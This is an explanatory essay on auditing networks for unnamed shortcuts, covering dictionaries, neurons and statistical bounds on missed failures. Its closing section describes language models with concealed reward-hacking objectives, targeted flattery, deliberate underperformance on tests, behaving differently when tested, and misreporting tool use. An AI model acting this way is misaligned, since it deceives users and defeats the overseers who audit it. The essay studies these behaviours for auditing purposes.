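The effect of a feature with score $a$ on an output $m$ is the change in $m$ when she sets the score to zero. Running the network again for every feature would take too long, so she can estimate the change from the slope:

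$$m(x \mid a = 0) - m(x) \approx -a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

If a feature has a score of 4 and the raw score for "severe" rises by 0.5 for each unit of that feature score, removing the feature should lower the raw score by about 2. TCAV uses a similar slope, but only for directions the auditor has chosen, and it ignores the size of the effect.

In the last step, she should compare the rebuilt activations with and without the feature, as *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* does (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026). If she used the original activations as the baseline, the difference would also include everything the dictionary failed to rebuild. Removing a feature changes the activations, not the film, so she should still confirm a suspected tag by pasting it onto films.

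### Shortcuts found with a dictionary

Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced an early version of this audit, called SHIFT, in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using the activations of a language model with only 70 million parameters. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly and there were no conflict cases for error analysis to find.

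They identified 67 features that contributed to the classifier's accuracy. For each one, they read the passages of general text that activated it most strongly and checked which words it made more likely. They removed the 55 features they judged irrelevant to the task, including features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

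| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Restricted to listed concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier mostly sorted people by gender. After the features were removed, it nearly stopped doing so, and retraining it on the same biased biographies brought its accuracy close to that of a classifier trained on balanced data. The classifier restricted to listed concepts, which resembles a concept bottleneck model, improved less.

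This is good evidence that a dictionary can expose a shortcut that the labelled data don't reveal. It is weaker evidence that an auditor would recognise a shortcut she did not expect. Marks and colleagues did not give the method a description of the shortcut, but they had built the dataset around gender, so they knew what an irrelevant feature was likely to look like.

*BlueGlass* (Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl, 2025) reports a less expected cue. The researchers trained a top-k autoencoder on Grounding DINO, an object detection model, and looked at the 64 objects that most strongly activated each feature. One feature responded to hands and was often active when the model predicted handheld objects, such as knives and mobile phones, even when the object was missing or hard to make out.

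Nandigramwar and colleagues suggest that the model may use hands as a shortcut. They did not report removing the feature or editing hands out of pictures, so they completed only the first part of the audit. The hand feature and the knife prediction could occur together just because hands and knives appear together in pictures. Someone would also have to decide whether a hand is a shortcut or reasonable context for identifying a blurred object.

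### Good at finding concepts, poor at detecting them

Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record. Peng and colleagues argue that the autoencoders do poorly at detecting or changing a concept someone has already named, but do well at finding out which concepts matter.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on a sparse autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the language model's activations. Wu and colleagues tested how well different methods detected 500 concepts, and four simpler methods beat the autoencoder. Prompting and fine-tuning also worked better than the autoencoder for making a model talk about a chosen concept. After results like these, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

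Learned features have had some successes. Movva and colleagues looked for properties of news headlines that predict how many readers engage with them. Hypotheses from an autoencoder were statistically significant more often than those from other methods, and raters found them more helpful. Movva's team also used features to study which chatbot answers people prefer, and found that people often preferred toxic ones. Ravuru and Srivastava's code patterns had found nothing in one part of a similar collection of preference data. Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature for "rabbit" was active in a language model before the model wrote the line of verse that ended in that word.

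This distinction suits an auditor, who can test a listed concept with a probe or an edit and use the dictionary to look for concepts she hasn't listed. Peng and colleagues add that unreliable features can still be useful for discovery, because once a feature has suggested a concept, people can label the data for that concept and check the hypothesis without the feature.

But this check catches only false alarms. If the dictionary has no feature for the tag, the engineer has no hypothesis to check. Peng and colleagues attribute the poor detection results to the fact that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activations. This also limits discovery, because the dictionary can't reveal a concept that is lost in the reconstruction. The positive results show that dictionaries find some unknown concepts, but not what share of them.

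### What the dictionary fails to rebuild

The dictionary does have one big advantage over a list of concepts, which is that the auditor can calculate exactly what it leaves out. The activations are the sum of the reconstruction and the reconstruction error:

$$x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon(x)$$

In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained, the error made up only 1–15% of the variance in the activations. Removing it from the main pathway between layers still severely disrupted the model's performance on a grammar task. Removing the errors from individual components did less damage.

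Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error in three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They fitted a linear map that predicts the error from the original activations, and split the error into the part this map predicts and the rest:

$$\varepsilon(x) = Bx + \varepsilon_{\text{nonlinear}}(x)$$

The linear part accounted for 15–72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. It shrank as dictionaries grew, which suggests that it contains features that a larger dictionary would learn. In the models' middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active features per input was fixed. A better encoder reduced the total error by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

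Both parts affected the model's predictions, roughly in proportion to their size. Engels and colleagues also found that large and small dictionaries do badly on mostly the same words in the same contexts. So if the engineer's dictionary rebuilds films from one scanner poorly, a larger one probably will too.

A shortcut could be in either part. Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear part contains few features of the simple kind that a dictionary can learn. When they trained new autoencoders on each part, 59% of the variance remained unexplained for the nonlinear part and 54% for the linear part. The difference is modest, and it doesn't rule out a shortcut that the network represents as something more complicated than a single direction.

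A small reconstruction error can also have a large effect on the output. Suppose the knee network's last layer has a total variance of 100. Half the films have tags, and one direction has the value 1 on tagged films and −1 on untagged ones, so it contributes a variance of 1. A dictionary that reconstructs everything except this direction explains 99% of the variance. But if the output gives the direction a weight of 5, a tag raises the score for "severe" by 10. The reconstruction loss depends on how much the activations vary, not on how the network uses them, so training only weakly favors including the tag in the dictionary.

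*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) provides some evidence that this happens. It repeated the experiment with professors and nurses using a dictionary specialised for rare concepts. Accuracy on the worst group after removing features was 88.5%, compared with 76.0% for a general dictionary. The paper attributes the gain partly to features that explain what the general dictionary had left in its error. However, some of the gain may come from better selection of which features to remove. The researchers chose them using balanced data with gender labels, whereas the 76.0% matches the result Marks and colleagues got from human judgement.

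Later methods treat the error as a component with its own effects. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), from Anthropic, replaces parts of a language model with a component similar to a sparse autoencoder and draws a graph of how features lead to one output. *circuit-tracer*, a software package for making such graphs, calculates the direct effects of both the features and the "error nodes". An auditor can therefore see how much of an output depends on the error, but the error nodes have no names and she cannot break them down further. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* notes that error nodes often have considerable influence, especially on rare or unusual prompts. An unexpected shortcut is also likely to cause trouble on such prompts.

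### Do two dictionaries agree?

If the engineer trains a second autoencoder on the same activations, with only the random starting values changed, she may get quite different features. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, examined the problem using artificial activations that they made from known features, with about 60 active at a time. They then measured how closely the learned directions matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. These are the results for data in which all features were equally common:

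| Number of true features | Standard autoencoder | Top-k autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.810 |
| 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.227 |
| 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.181 |

Recovery also got worse when some features were much rarer than others, as they are in real data. Nobody knows how many features a real network has, so an auditor can't tell which row applies to her dictionary.

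Choi and colleagues suspected that the encoder was part of the problem, because it has to estimate all the scores in one pass. Their method instead works out the best scores for each input separately throughout training. It recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. On real vision and language models, it made dictionaries from different runs 17.6% more consistent than the average of six other methods, and scores 35.9% more consistent. In the artificial data, methods that gave consistent results also tended to recover the true features. But consistency does not prove that a dictionary is complete, since two runs can miss the same rare feature.

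Peng, Kleinberg and Garg are more optimistic about ordinary autoencoders in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn text into lists of numbers. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features.

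They explain this with a theorem that if activations are sums of a few basic features, a dictionary that is too small learns the most common ones, and larger dictionaries add rarer ones. This could reconcile the two sets of findings, because dictionaries would agree on common features and differ on the rest. It is also a problem for an auditor looking for a scanner mark that appears on one film in a thousand, since only a large dictionary would learn the mark, if any did.

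The theorem also assumes that, for any two features, the data include inputs where the first is active without the second, and the reverse. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg point out that nobody could separate two features that always occur together. If every film of severe arthritis in the engineer's archive has a tag and no other film does, her dictionary may learn one feature for both, and she would probably name it "severe arthritis". Training the dictionary on films from many hospitals would help, as long as some of the hospitals use tags differently. Marks and colleagues avoided a similar problem by interpreting their features on general text, where gender and profession vary separately.

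In a 2026 study described by Hoang and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of autoencoders at their random starting values. These partly random autoencoders did about as well as fully trained ones at detecting concepts and at changing a model's output through its features. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the features the model uses. The engineer could also run her audit with a partly random dictionary. If the names and effects are equally convincing, she should rely on her edits to films and give the names little weight.

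### Wrong names and scattered shortcuts

A feature's name is a guess based on the inputs that activate it most. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats both concepts and features as sets of inputs and shows that the two need not match. In its illustration, three features cover all pictures of tigers, but one of them also responds to cars. Someone who saw only that feature's strongest examples might call it "tiger".

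Even an accurate description of what activates a feature may not describe what the feature does. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded how the model's output changed. The changes rarely had a consistent direction, and features that helped with operations such as copying had especially varied effects. A feature named "bone edge" could therefore support a sound diagnosis on one film and respond to the border of a tag on another. The engineer should test it on several kinds of film before she accepts it as valid.

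A dictionary can also divide one shortcut among many features. Suppose the tag raises the score for "severe" by 3, but the dictionary splits it into 30 features for different positions, sizes and letter shapes, each adding 0.1 on a typical film. If 50 valid features each add 0.2, an engineer who reads the top 50 will find nothing wrong, although the tag has more influence than any valid sign. She could reduce this risk by grouping features that have similar directions or tend to be active together, and removing each group as a whole. In the experiment with biographies, the researchers removed 55 features to deal with what was mainly one shortcut, and they had considered only features whose individual effects passed a threshold.

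### Reading the neurons directly

Some researchers now argue that auditors may not need a dictionary. Researchers turned to autoencoders largely because many neurons, the individual hidden units in the blocks between a language model's attention layers, seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 features explained most of a model's performance on a grammar task, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half.

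*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found instead that neurons give explanations as compact as those from autoencoders. The disagreement may be partly about the word "neuron", which Marks and colleagues used for any single coordinate of the model's activations, including those outside the hidden layers of these blocks.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata offered the working hypothesis that most neurons are understandable and that the field had misread its early evidence. Researchers could make sense of almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive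 and negative activations separately.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), kept only the most active neurons for each word of text. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that keeping 7.8% of the neurons in the relevant parts of one model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai then tested 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them, so auditors of large models would have many neurons to examine. The largest model in one family needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest.

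*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron added the name "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron was active did not mention "John", so labeling is a problem for neurons as well. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which suggests that a shortcut could be just as spread out.

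In Part 2 of the same work, neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. This is much like the pattern Peng and colleagues describe for autoencoders.

Neurons have no reconstruction error, because they are part of the network and not an approximation of it. An auditor who examined every neuron in a block would cover everything the block computes. But if she examined only the most active neurons, whatever the others compute would go unexplained. She would also have to examine the attention layers.

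### Which part of the missing premise remains

The engineer needed to know that her list included every shortcut her network could rely on before she could conclude that it uses none. A dictionary lets her replace this premise with three narrower claims.

First, the features and the reconstruction error together contain everything the layer passes on, because the error is defined as whatever the features leave out. If no connection bypasses the layer, any shortcut the network has picked up from the film must be in the features or the error. Her list of clinical concepts did not offer this guarantee.

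The second claim is that the error contains no shortcut. She can test this on her films by removing the error and seeing which diagnoses change. If none change and the scores stay nearly the same, the error matters little on those films, though it could still matter at a clinic with a different scanner. If many change, she can inspect those films, but she still won't know what in the error caused the changes.

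The third claim is that she has recognised every shortcut among the features, including any that the dictionary has split into several weak ones or merged with a valid sign. The dictionary cannot establish this. It gives her a much longer list that does not depend on what she anticipated, but she still has to work out what the entries mean. If she reads 200 of 30,000 features and judges them all valid, the tag may still be among the other 29,800, or it may be among the 200 and mislabelled.

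## Can an auditor put a number on what has not been found?

An auditor who has read 200 of 30,000 features doesn't know how much she has missed. People who count wild animals, check drugs for side effects or test software face the same problem, and they have methods for estimating how much a search has missed. An auditor can borrow these methods, but each depends on an assumption about her search. When she is looking for shortcuts, that assumption often fails in a way that makes the estimate too low.

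### No failures in 3,000 films

Suppose the engineer checks 3,000 randomly chosen films and finds no failures. A failure might be a wrong diagnosis, or a diagnosis that changes when she removes everything her concepts leave out. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean results in a row is $(1-p)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

so $3/n$ is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For 3,000 films it is 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses.

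This is the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests of language models. If none of 520 test prompts produces a harmful answer, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.57%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that no trial participant had.

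A clean result is weak evidence against rare failures because a faulty network would probably pass too. A network that fails on one film in 10,000 has a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 films without a failure.

The rule also assumes independent trials. If the 3,000 films come from 300 patients with ten films each, films from the same patient will tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur describes the standard correction, which divides the number of trials by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of films per patient and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 films count as about 1,580 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 0.19%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

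A bigger problem is that the bound, like any result from a random sample, applies only to inputs like those tested. A bound from the archive therefore does not cover the clinic that tags every film. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the two sets resembled each other about three times as much as they resembled the queries. Kaur adds that real attacks might look more like the test prompts than ordinary queries do.

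The auditor also has to recognise a failure when she sees one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone told that a drug had no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the engineer counts only wrong diagnoses as failures, every film that the network gets right because of the tag counts as a success.

### Will the next case be something new?

Often a search does find problems, and the auditor wants to know whether it has found every kind. Suppose a search flags 1,000 suspicious films, and she sorts them by cause. Most causes appear many times, but 25 films are the only example of their type. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next flagged film will be of a new type is

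$$\frac{\text{types seen exactly once}}{\text{cases seen}} = \frac{25}{1{,}000} = 2.5\%$$

We can see why by taking each film out of the pile in turn and asking whether it would have been a surprise given the other 999. For 25 of the 1,000 films, it would have been.

I. J. Good published the method in 1953. It came out of work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park on breaking codes, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for independent samples: with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the estimate is off by no more than

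$$\frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}$$

For 1,000 films and 95% confidence, the margin is 16 percentage points, so the guarantee allows a true probability of up to about 19%. The actual error is usually much smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible mix of types. With a million cases, the margin shrinks to half a percentage point.

Many types can remain unseen even when the next flagged film is unlikely to contain a new one. Ecologists estimate the number of unseen species with a formula by Anne Chao, which squares the number of species seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. If the engineer has 25 types seen once and ten seen twice, the formula gives about 31 unseen types. *Knowing when to stop* (2025), which uses the method to plan catalogues of medieval chant, notes that Chao's estimates are lower bounds. The engineer may therefore have at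 least 31 types left to find, even though only one flagged film in 40 would contain a new type.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied these methods to software testing. A fuzzer tries to make a program fail by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Böhme treats each input as a captured animal and each behaviour it triggers, such as the path it takes through the code, as a species. Suppose a fuzzer has run 10 million inputs without an error, and 40 paths have appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input takes a new path is then 4 in a million. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that this figure is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error, because an input that did so would also count as something new.

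Böhme tested the approach by fuzzing six security-critical programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates had reasonably low bias and improved as the number of inputs grew. This was encouraging because the fuzzer chose new inputs based on what earlier ones had found, which breaks the assumption of independent samples. But the result covers only inputs that the fuzzer would generate and errors that the testing tools can detect.

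Shortcuts are harder to count than paths through a program. A computer can tell two paths apart, but the engineer has to decide whether a tag in the left corner and a tag in the right corner are one type or two. If she merges her 25 single films into broader types, the estimate drops to zero without further searching. And if her search can't flag a faint scanner pattern, films with that pattern never enter the pile, however many there are, so the 2.5% is only the chance that the next *flagged* film is of a new type.

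She could instead count kinds of input. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good-Turing to estimate how often a deployed system will encounter situations for which it has too few examples. For the knee network, a situation might be a combination of hospital, scanner and camera angle. The estimate could show her that a new clinic's films are unfamiliar, but she has to choose which properties define a situation, and she may leave out the tag.

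### Two teams and what they have in common

If two teams search separately, the overlap between their findings gives some idea of how much both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 shortcuts, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The first team found six of the second team's ten, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the shortcuts, its 12 findings imply a total of 20:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

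Together the teams have found 16 different shortcuts, so about four remain. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals by tagging some, releasing them and seeing how many tagged ones turn up in a second catch. Chapman's version, $(n_1+1)(n_2+1)/(m+1) - 1$, gives an estimated total of 19.4 shortcuts for the same lists.

*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) states the main assumption, that every member of the population is equally likely to be caught. Suppose there are 40 shortcuts, of which 20 are visible marks and 20 are faint patterns that neither team's tools can detect. The first team finds 12 of the visible ones and the second finds 10, with six in common. The estimate is still 20, although 24 shortcuts remain unfound. Teams that share training, tools and ideas about what a shortcut looks like will tend to have this problem.

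The estimate can also be too high. If the teams divide the work, they will have few findings in common. With lists of the same length, an overlap of two would give an estimate of 60 shortcuts. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because the other team is unlikely to make the same mistake. If two of the second team's findings are false alarms that the first team did not report, the correct estimate is 12 × 8 / 6, or 16, which leaves only two shortcuts to find.

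The teams cannot use their two lists to check for shared blind spots. The lists give three counts: shortcuts found only by the first team, only by the second, and by both. The method uses all three to estimate the total and each team's success rate, which leaves no data to test the assumption. A third team would help, especially if it searched in a very different way, but it could not reveal shortcuts that none of the three can detect.

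Software engineers have used capture-recapture since Eick and colleagues applied it to estimate the total number of defects from those that different inspectors found. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that the true number of defects was unknown in Eick's 13 review sessions, so those sessions could not show whether the estimates were accurate. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for using the method on incomplete records of what AI agents did. It tests them on synthetic data and cites a similar method for estimating the completeness of a language model's security audit of a web application.

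### What an empty search is worth

Researchers can also judge a search by planting shortcuts and measuring how many it finds. Suppose a search finds 70% of planted shortcuts and never reports one in a clean network. Before running it, the engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that her network relies on an unnamed shortcut.

Out of 100 such networks, 20 would have a shortcut. The search would find it in 14 and miss it in six. It would also find nothing in the 80 clean networks, so 86 networks would have an empty result. Six of those 86 have a shortcut, so an empty result lowers her probability of a shortcut from 20% to 7%.

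Kaur gives the general formula in terms of odds. If $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the rate of false alarms on clean models, then after an empty search

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

With no false alarms, odds of 0.25 become 0.075, which is again a probability of 7%. False alarms make an empty result less informative, because clean networks then produce one less often. If the search raises a false alarm on 40% of clean networks, an empty result lowers the probability only to 11%. Kaur says laboratories routinely build models with a known capability, which they could use to measure $d$, but almost never report the rate.

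The 7% is too low if natural shortcuts are harder to find than planted ones. The table shows by how much, again starting from 20% and assuming no false alarms.

| Detection rate for natural shortcuts | Probability of a shortcut after an empty search |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 70% | 7.0% |
| 30% | 14.9% |
| 10% | 18.4% |

The detection rate is uncertain even for planted shortcuts. If the 70% comes from finding seven of ten planted shortcuts, the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 93%, and the probability of a shortcut after an empty search could be from 2% to 14%.

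The search that Arcuschin and colleagues tested detected 85% of planted biases. If that rate applied to every bias, an empty result would lower a 20% probability that a given bias exists to 3.6%. But the search cannot detect a bias outside the range of what it proposes, so an empty result should leave the auditor's estimate for such a bias unchanged.

Repeating the search helps only if a new attempt could find what the first one missed. Two independent searches, each with a 70% detection rate, would lower the probability to 2.2%. But if a search misses a scanner pattern because its captions never mention scanners, running it again won't help. Kaur similarly argues that when an expert tries to provoke harmful behaviour with a hundred prompts, each based on the reply to the last, the prompts count as a single trial.

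The starting probability matters too. If the engineer thinks that 90% of networks trained on hospital archives rely on some unnamed shortcut, the same empty search still leaves a 73% probability that this network does.

### Certifying a whole class of groups

The estimates so far quantify what a search missed. Fairness research instead offers a guarantee that covers every test in a very large class without anyone running each one separately.

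*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) starts with a classifier that accepts black men and white women and rejects everyone else. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of each gender and half of each race. An auditor who tests race and gender separately will find nothing wrong, although the classifier rejects every black woman. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that such failures are common in practice, even after developers have applied standard methods to make a classifier fair.

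Kearns and colleagues therefore have the auditor choose a class of groups, such as all those that combinations of recorded attributes can define. A classifier passes at tolerance $\gamma$ if every group $g$ in the class satisfies

$$\Pr[g] \times \big|\,\text{acceptance rate in } g - \text{overall acceptance rate}\,\big| \le \gamma$$

Black women are a quarter of the population in the example, and their acceptance rate is 0 instead of 0.5. Multiplying their share of the population by that gap gives 0.125, so the classifier fails at any tolerance below 0.125.

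The amount of data needed depends on how complicated the class is, and can grow much more slowly than the number of groups. With $d$ yes-or-no attributes there can be $2^d$ groups (262,144 for eighteen attributes), but the number of cases needed grows only in proportion to $d$.

Computing time is the harder problem. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfairly treated group is essentially equivalent to a standard learning problem: finding a rule in the class that predicts the classifier's decisions better than chance. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can always do this in a reasonable time, even for simple combinations of attributes. Ordinary learning methods often succeed anyway, and Kearns and colleagues used them to audit and train classifiers on community crime data with 18 protected attributes. The auditor can directly check the violation for any group such a method finds,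 but a search that finds none doesn't prove that none exists, because the method may have missed the best rule.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues developed a similar guarantee, multicalibration, for models that output probabilities. Among patients to whom a calibrated network gives a 70% chance of arthritis, about 70% have it. Multicalibration requires this to hold approximately within every group in a chosen class. Their algorithm trains such a model efficiently if it has an efficient learner for the class, so it faces the same computational difficulty.

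The engineer could use Kearns's version for false positives to look for the tag. It multiplies the share of all patients who are healthy and in the group by the difference between the group's false-positive rate and the overall rate. If the earlier network that reads only the tag is tested on 10,000 films with 500 conflict cases, healthy patients with tags make up 2.5% of the films. The network calls all of them diseased, compared with 5% of healthy patients overall, so the product is 0.025 × 0.95, or about 0.024. An audit would catch this with a tolerance of 0.01 but not 0.03. With only 10 conflict cases, the product is 0.0005, which she could hardly distinguish from chance.

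She also needs a class that contains the group of tagged films. If nobody recorded the tag, combinations of age, sex and other recorded attributes may not pick those films out. She could use a broader class, such as every group that a small neural network can identify from the film itself. That class could include the tagged group without anyone naming the tag, but she would need more data and the search would be harder.

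An auditor can't include every possible group because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it gets wrong. Agarwal's impossibility result sets a separate limit on certifying behaviour over an open-ended range of inputs. A guarantee of this kind therefore covers one class of groups, one tolerance and one population.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

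Language models may answer billions of questions, far more than anyone can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to predict a model's behavior in a larger deployment. They measure how likely each question is to produce a given harmful answer, even if it never does so in the test. Then they track how the highest of these probabilities rise as the number of questions grows.

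Call the probability for the worst of $n$ questions $Q(n)$. Their method assumes that, for large $n$,

$$-\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big) = a + b \log n$$

and fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a probability of $10^{-6}$, and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrank from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, so the formula predicts that it will shrink by the same factor for each further tenfold increase. The forecast is about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 questions and about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

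Jones and colleagues tested this on questions about how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of tests, the method underestimated the worst question's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. They did not test forecasts for more than 1,000 times as many questions as they had sampled, or study what happens when users start asking different kinds of questions.

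Other methods make rare events easier to sample. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) searches for inputs that produce a rare output, then corrects for the search. This worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal scores. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. If that version gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to write each of those answers, the original's rate is one in 10,000. This method needs far fewer samples than testing the original directly.

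*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event in steps. If 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long answer is 0.1%. The researchers generated their prompts artificially, and the estimates varied substantially with the method they used. They warn against reading the results as rates for real users.

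All these methods need someone to specify the behaviour first, because a program has to recognise it in each answer. They can estimate how often a known failure will happen but can't count failures that nobody has described.

### A bound on behaviours nobody listed

Researchers at OpenAI have tried to set a limit on unlisted misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and have a new model write the next reply. An automated audit then searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI says it has started using the method before releasing models (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026).

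To check whether they had missed anything, the researchers also audited about 700,000 samples of real use after the release of GPT-5.4. They assumed that there were at most ten new types of misbehaviour, and that the audit would always recognise a type that appeared at least ten times. They then looked for the smallest rate $\theta$ at which a type would be very unlikely to appear fewer than ten times among the $N$ samples:

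$$\Pr\big[\text{Binomial}(N, \theta) < 10\big] \le \frac{0.05}{10}$$

Dividing 5% by ten keeps the total chance of missing any of the ten types below 5%. For 700,000 samples, $\theta$ is 0.00286%, so a type occurring at that rate would appear 20 times on average. The audit found no new type, so under these assumptions the researchers can say with 95% confidence that no unlisted type occurs more often than about 29 times in a million samples.

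Of these estimates, this one comes closest to what the engineer wants, because nobody had to name the behaviours it covers. But it depends heavily on the audit recognising them. If the audit recognises only 70% of the types that appear ten times, a type above the threshold would escape at least 30% of the time. In one test of this by Williams and colleagues, an audit of simulated conversations would have caught "calculator hacking" in an earlier model, which used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. They call this limited evidence because it involves a single, fairly common behaviour. An audit that reads replies could also miss a model that gives good answers for bad reasons, like a network that diagnoses arthritis correctly from a tag.

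Estimates from simulations can also be wrong because simulations differ from real use. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in calculator hacking 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the simulated and real environments. Simulations may also miss rarer failures entirely. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, and if it depends on a tool that earlier models didn't have, conversations from those models may never trigger it.

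## Does the same gap appear when language models are audited for unknown dispositions?

Developers of language models also audit from lists, but they list test scenarios instead of concepts. For example, a user might ask for help with something dangerous, or an AI agent might come across a password it has no permission to use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) presents fixed tests of this kind as a way to measure known risks, alongside monitoring and adversarial auditing. The auditor wants to rule out harmful dispositions, meaning tendencies to act harmfully under certain conditions. A disposition that none of her scenarios triggers is the counterpart of an unnamed shortcut.

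Suppose a model gives only positive feedback to users who say they work at Anthropic, and treats everyone else normally. If nobody in the auditor's 1,000 scenarios mentions working there, this model could behave like a normal one in all of them, just as the two knee networks gave the same results for shape and texture. Another 1,000 scenarios won't help unless one of them includes such a user.

The analogy is imperfect. An auditor can ask a language model about itself and follow up on strange replies, which gives her evidence she can't get from a knee network. But a language model can also recognise a test and behave differently in it, because the text of a test scenario rarely matches that of a real conversation and the model can respond to the differences. The knee network receives only pixels, so it gives a film the same score in an audit as in a clinic.

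### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested auditors with a blind game. Some of the researchers trained a model to have and conceal an objective involving reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way training scores a model's answers. Teams who did not know the objective then tried to find it. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

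Auditors' results depended on the kind of access they had. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) summarises the game as showing that methods based on sparse autoencoders, which need the model's activations, could recover the objective, while asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. In another 2025 game, auditors with black-box access, who could only send text and read the replies, failed to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

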